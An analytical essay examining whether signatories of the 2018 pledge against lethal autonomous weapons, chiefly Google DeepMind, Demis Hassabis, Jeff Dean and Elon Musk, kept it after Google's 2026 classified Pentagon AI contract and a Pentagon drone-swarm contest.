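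Suppose the Pentagon has Gemini pick people out of surveillance images and send their positions to an armed drone, which fires unless an operator stops it in time. The drone is a lethal autonomous weapon because nobody decides on each attack, but officials could say that the operator provides appropriate oversight. Now suppose there is no operator. Under the contract, the Pentagon should not do this, but Google would still have no veto unless the attack was unlawful. No treaty bans such weapons, and Bullock notes that autonomous targeting can be lawful in some circumstances. If Gemini's filters blocked the task, Google would have to remove them, on Bullock's reading. Google probably wouldn't know how Gemini was being used anyway, since it cannot see what users ask its models on networks cut off from the internet.

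The sentence on weapons may still have some value as a record of what both parties considered improper. A senator or a future official could use it against a programme that ignored it, but only if somebody found out about the programme and was free to talk about it. Lawfare also cautions that whether limits in the Pentagon's AI deals are enforceable depends on the type of agreement, because some types fall outside the standard federal contracting rules and disputes are then handled under whatever terms the parties negotiated.

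### Google's defence, and the companies and staff who disagreed

A Google spokesperson told Reuters that giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models, with "industry-standard practices and terms", was a responsible way to support national security, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. The company said it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. It had pulled out of a Pentagon drone-swarm contest that February, which fits a distinction between supplying a general tool and building a weapon.

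This defence has some technical support. A DeepMind researcher who disliked the deal conceded in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone, but was more worried about the precedent for later models. However, a model can choose a drone's targets without running on the drone, and the contract mentions target selection.

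The claim about standard terms is partly true. By 1 May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies for "any lawful use". Google's known terms still look looser than OpenAI's, because OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety mechanisms. Experts cited in Warren's letter found that OpenAI's published wording on autonomous weapons did not constrain the Pentagon, so the difference there may be small.

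Anthropic is the main counterexample. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, says that its earlier Pentagon contract explicitly included red lines. In February 2026 the company refused to accept use for all lawful purposes, because it wanted guarantees against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the armed forces and their contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic sued, and the case was still running in July. Google can fairly cite this as evidence that refusing is expensive, but it is also evidence that the Pentagon once signed firmer terms, so the wording Google accepted became standard only recently and under pressure.

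More than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse the work. It reached him on the day Google signed the agreement, and by early May it had about 1,000 signatures. The employees argued that Google could not know how the military used its models on classified systems, and that only refusing all classified work would guarantee that the company had no part in the harm. Their demand was much broader than the pledge because it would also have ruled out classified logistics and translation.

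In 2018, a protest had been enough to make Google give up Maven, but this time management told staff that the company "proudly" works with the military. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers, and that after Maven Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. Supporters of the pledge had hoped that scarce specialists could restrain military AI by withholding their labour, but by 2026 that had become harder to do at Google.

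### The four texts compared

| Text | Whom it binds | What it rules out | Whether it covers general-purpose models | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pledge (July 2018) | Each signatory, including DeepMind but not Google | Taking part in or supporting the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons | It does not say; the answer depends on what counts as "support" | Nobody |
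| Google's AI principles (June 2018) | All of Google | Designing or deploying any weapon whose principal purpose is to injure people, and some surveillance | Partly; Google would weigh how general the tool was and how closely it was involved | Google |
| Google's AI principles (February 2025) | All of Google | No named application; Google weighs benefits against risks | Yes, but with no specific ban | Google |
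| The Pentagon contract (April 2026) | Google and the Pentagon | Nothing lawful; autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight "should not" use the system | Yes, they are what Google is selling | Google has no veto over lawful use |

The pledge has never forbidden Google from writing, for example, guidance software for a missile that a soldier aims and fires. Google's own principles did forbid this from June 2018 until February 2025, but the company has since been free to build such software if it judges the benefits large enough. Google could therefore reverse its position on most weapons without breaking any promise DeepMind had made in the pledge.

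The revision did not release DeepMind from the pledge, because Google repealed its own rule and DeepMind had made its promise separately and in public. The post of 4 February 2025 does not mention the pledge or withdraw DeepMind's signature. That signature had hardly mattered while the 2018 principles were in force, because Google's rule on weapons was stricter than the pledge. After the repeal, DeepMind's narrower promise became the standard to hold it to.

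## Whether the signatories kept their promise

No public evidence shows that DeepMind has built a lethal autonomous weapon, or that any of its founders has worked on one. Critics accuse DeepMind and its founders of supporting such weapons by making a model that the Pentagon could use in one. Turner tried for months to stop the contract from inside DeepMind, left on 9 June 2026 when that failed, and has since made the fullest case for the accusation.

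### Turner's argument

Laid out as premises, the case is this:

1. The pledge forbids signatories from supporting lethal autonomous weapons as well as from working on them.
2. A company supports such weapons if it supplies its AI to a military that wants them and keeps no power to restrict how the military uses it.
3. A signatory who stays at that company and goes on building the AI is giving support of their own.

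Google signed such a contract in April 2026, and signatories stayed at the company. Turner concludes that their only honest options are to explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer hold it, or quit, which rules out silently keeping their names on it.

This conclusion is weaker than its premises imply. If staying counts as support, no explanation could reconcile it with the pledge, and the signatory would have to renounce the pledge or leave. By letting signatories explain, Turner concedes that there might be an answer to the premises, and writes only that the contract and Google's 2025 revision of its principles "appear to violate" the pledge. That level of confidence is about right for the contract, but the revision is a poor example because deleting a rule against weapons doesn't help anyone build one.

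The pledge plainly forbids support for lethal autonomous weapons. The word "support" needs a limit, or a signatory would break the promise by paying taxes in a country that buys these weapons. But wherever the limit falls, "support" has to cover something beyond taking part, or the pledge would not need the word.

The claim about supplying a military is easier to dispute, because failing to forbid a use is not the same as supporting it. A firm that sells lorries to an army doesn't support everything the army does with them, and Gemini is also a general tool. Google can add that its contract includes a limit on autonomous weapons, but this is a weaker defence because the limit isn't binding and is less strict than the pledge. Turner replies that Google cannot escape responsibility by agreeing not to look, and a lorry dealer who knows what the buyer is planning does have less of an excuse.

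In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon seeks to "unleash" AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to targeting, potentially in lethal strikes, according to Manson in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*. That shows that the Pentagon wants AI in targeting, but not that it wants attacks on people that no human has decided on. Some defence officials told Manson that generative AI should only translate commands and never control what drones do. Turner's premise depends on the Pentagon wanting such attacks, and the public evidence for that is suggestive at best.

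However, Google did agree to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. If it removed a filter that was stopping Gemini from picking out people for a drone to attack, it could no longer say that it had merely failed to forbid that use. Outsiders would be unlikely to find out about the removal.

The last premise moves from the company to the individual, and the natural defence is that a company's actions are not necessarily its employees' actions. Neither Hassabis nor Jeff Dean made the promise on Google's behalf. Someone who makes Gemini better at chemistry has contributed to a weapon only very indirectly, and it would be odd to accuse every engineer at Google of supporting lethal autonomous weapons.

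The defence is much weaker for Dean, who was Google's chief scientist and co-led Gemini, and for Hassabis, who ran the laboratory. They also made the promise personally, and Turner argues that a pledge binds people even when keeping it requires sacrifice.

### Hassabis and the seat at the table

Hassabis has not renounced the pledge. Ten days after Google revised its principles, he told Axios that he was on record against lethal autonomous weapons, "but some countries are building them". He made his better-known claim, that the principles had not changed, in an interview that April with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*. Perrigo asked whether he had compromised on the ban on military use, which was agreed when Google bought DeepMind, for a chance to build human-level AI.

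Hassabis said no, arguing that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he said, because the fundamental one had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. He also distinguished between technology that anyone can now download and bespoke work in areas such as cyber defence and biosecurity.

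Turner pointed out that the text had changed. He also objected that a promise to weigh each case on its merits isn't a principle, since nobody could ever be caught violating it. That is too harsh on Google's rules, because a company can reasonably decide some things case by case. But it is a good objection to using those rules as an answer to the pledge, which rules the weapons out whatever their benefits. Hassabis later said he was comfortable with Google's Pentagon work, according to TechSpot, and again mentioned cybersecurity and biosecurity, but a contract for every lawful use covers far more than those two fields.

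Hassabis seems to be staying at Google because he thinks he can do more from inside. Turner quotes him telling his biographer that he had first wanted "trustless" safety arrangements, which would work whoever was in charge. He later put his energy into building trust and having a seat at the table when safety questions came up. Turner replies that Hassabis had that seat for all of these contracts, and that Google's terms were still "near the floor" of what seemed possible.

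Turner had given Hassabis a 25-page proposal of contract language and oversight mechanisms to help him influence the contract. Hassabis sent it to senior policy staff. Junior staff reviewed it, the senior staff never got back to Turner, and a few weeks later Google signed. This is decent evidence that insiders had little influence on the contract, but it is not conclusive, because nobody outside Google knows what terms the company would have accepted without Hassabis. Turner admits that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse.

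In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he and Pichai told staff that Hassabis would keep advising on models and research. They did not mention military work.

### The drone swarm contest

Google turned down one weapons project in 2026. The project was a $100 million contest for software that turns a commander's spoken or typed orders into instructions for a fleet of drones. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys from technology companies, opened the contest on 13 January. A senior official said the software would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness of these systems" (DIU, 2026).

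The contest has five phases. The first involves only software, and later ones move to real vehicles. Manson reports that the later phases include "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". The Pentagon's published wording leaves open who would approve an attack.

Google entered the Pentagon's drone swarm contest and was among the successful applicants, but withdrew on 11 February. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", and a spokesperson later said the company wanted to focus on projects where its models work best. Some staff on the bid were disappointed, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*.

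The withdrawal is the best evidence that ethical objections still stopped something at Google in 2026, but it is incomplete. Nobody has published what the review concluded, so the review may not have caused the withdrawal, and no report connects either to the pledge. Even if the review did cause it, such a review works only when Google knows what a project is for. Reviewers would have had nothing to examine when an officer on a classified network asked Gemini for a list of targets.

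Musk had signed the pledge and argued against making "new tools for killing people", but his company SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI later won a place in the contest. Manson's sources expected them to work on the entire project together. OpenAI planned to limit its part in one team's bid to converting commanders' instructions, with no role in targeting or operating the swarm. Neither SpaceX nor xAI answered Manson's request for comment.

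Anthropic also submitted a proposal to the drone swarm contest, while it was arguing with the Pentagon over its refusal to allow fully autonomous weapons. It did not think the contest conflicted with that refusal, according to a person quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*. Its model would have translated orders and coordinated the drones without choosing targets, and a human could have monitored the swarm and stopped it. The Pentagon did not select the proposal. Anthropic did not exist when FLI announced the pledge, but its reasoning shows how a company can sincerely oppose autonomous weapons and still consider some work on drone swarms acceptable.

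### Is a swarm under spoken command an autonomous weapon?

Whether a drone swarm counts as a lethal autonomous weapon depends on the order it is given. If a sergeant points out three tanks and tells the drones to destroy them, a person has chosen the targets and the software only works out which drone goes where. Something like this happened in a separate Pentagon experiment in January, in which a lead drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks. The contractor, Auterion, said that a human operator had designated the targets, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). That swarm would not have been a lethal autonomous weapon even if the tanks had been real and crewed.

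The contest's guidance gives a different sample order, which tells drones to hold position and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". It doesn't specify what they should do then. If they are meant to attack, the drones have to determine what counts as a threat, and when the threat is a person, no human has decided on that particular attack. The swarm would then be a lethal autonomous weapon, even though the sergeant gave the command in plain English and understood every word of it.

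Anthropic's point about a human who can stop the swarm doesn't change this, because stopping an attack is human oversight, which is weaker than deciding on the attack. The operator also may not always be able to stop one, because the guidance requires the software to keep working when jamming or terrain cuts the connection. The guidance also requires companies to show operators when they are out of contact, to prevent "false assumptions of control". That requirement is sensible, but it implies that operators will sometimes have no control.

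A company that only converts speech into instructions for moving drones probably stays within the pledge. One that continues through the targeting phases is much more likely to break it, since the pledge covers weapons still in development. It is unknown whether SpaceX and xAI reached those phases. The contest was meant to take six months, but Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (19 November 2026) reports that the Pentagon still promised results only "at its completion" and named no companies.

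### Jeff Dean

Of the signatories at Google, Dean, a senior executive, did the most in public. Early in 2026 he reaffirmed the pledge on social media and objected to using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. In March, at Turner's urging, he signed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. Google was negotiating with the government at the time.

The New York Times reported on 18 March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven after the protests of 2018. Google researchers' signatures on the brief made these officials more worried that the company might back out again. Google and the Pentagon still signed the contract less than six weeks later.

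Over lunch that month, Turner asked Dean to do more and use his position. Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the contract by threatening to leave, and guesses that he never made the threat, because otherwise the contract would contain at least some binding limits. The guess is reasonable, but the lack of binding limits is weak evidence for it. Dean may have threatened to leave and found that Google preferred the contract to keeping him, or he may have pressed for binding terms that the Pentagon refused, as it had refused Anthropic's.

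On 5 August Google announced that Dean was leaving after 27 years. *Google Overhauls AI Leadership as Hassabis Steps Aside, Dean Leaves* (Jungco, 2026) reports that he and several other senior engineers were starting a company called Discovery Loop. Turner welcomed the departure as honouring the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information links it to the contract. In his announcement, Pichai said instead that Dean wanted to try something new, and named Google as a founding investor in the company and a partner in its research on machine learning systems. If Dean left on principle, he did so quietly and on good terms with Google.

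Few others have resigned over the contract. Turner knew of one, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android, who said management had lost its moral compass. More people are known to have resigned over Maven.

### Three readings of "support"

Whether each signatory kept the promise depends on what "support" covers. On the narrowest reading, the word adds almost nothing, and only people who work directly on a lethal autonomous weapon break the pledge. Turner's reading is the widest. Suchman offered one in between when she signed in 2018. She said researchers should keep track of how others use their technology, speak out if it is going into autonomous weapons, and refuse to help put it there.

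| Signatory | Direct work only | Suchman's standard | Turner's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Kept, on the public evidence | Broken, because it cannot track classified use | Broken |
| Hassabis | Kept, on the public evidence | Mostly broken; he opposes the weapons in general but accepts the contract | Broken unless he explains, renounces or leaves |
| Dean | Kept, on the public evidence | Partly kept; he spoke out but could not track classified use | Broken from April to August 2026, then kept |
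| Musk | Broken if his companies develop a swarm that chooses human targets | Same, and he has made no known objection to the targeting phases | Broken |

DeepMind does nearly as badly by Suchman's standard as by Turner's, but for a different reason. A laboratory that has promised to track how others use its technology cannot let a customer run it on a network the laboratory cannot see. It would have to refuse or insist on some form of independent inspection. Dean does fairly well by Suchman's standard because it doesn't require employees to resign over a contract they opposed.

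Musk controls SpaceX, so he can't say that the decision was his employer's. His companies joined a project to build weapons, though it remains uncertain whether those weapons are autonomous in the pledge's sense. Applying Turner's standard doesn't require settling that question, because xAI has also given the Pentagon broad access to its models on classified networks, as Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports.

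Suchman's reading seems the most defensible. The narrow reading makes "nor support" redundant, and under Turner's, people would be responsible for uses they did not choose and may have fought against. Suchman also gave her reading at the launch, long before anyone needed one that would condemn or clear Google. Still, she was one signatory among thousands, and Hassabis could honestly say he never agreed to her reading.

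### The other signatories

Almost nothing is known about whether the other five thousand or so signatories kept the pledge. FLI set up no monitoring, and journalists have followed only the famous signatories. Anyone who broke the pledge by working on a classified project could not talk about it, and people who turned down a job to keep it would usually have no reason to mention it.

Turner also criticises signatories outside Google. At a conference in February 2026, Stuart Russell agreed on stage to ask his organisation, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, for a statement supporting AI companies facing government coercion. According to Turner, neither the statement nor a promised poll of members ever appeared. Yoshua Bengio also stayed publicly silent. Neither man breached the pledge, though both may have been timid. Neither was supplying the Pentagon, and the pledge doesn't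 oblige signatories to protest against other people's contracts.

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military uses of AI, particularly logistics. This is close to the distinction made in the pledge. However, the survey measured researchers' opinions, not signatories' conduct, and it predates the war in Ukraine and the Pentagon's contracts with the AI laboratories. Respondents also risked nothing by stating an opinion, so the survey is a poor guide to how many would refuse such work today.
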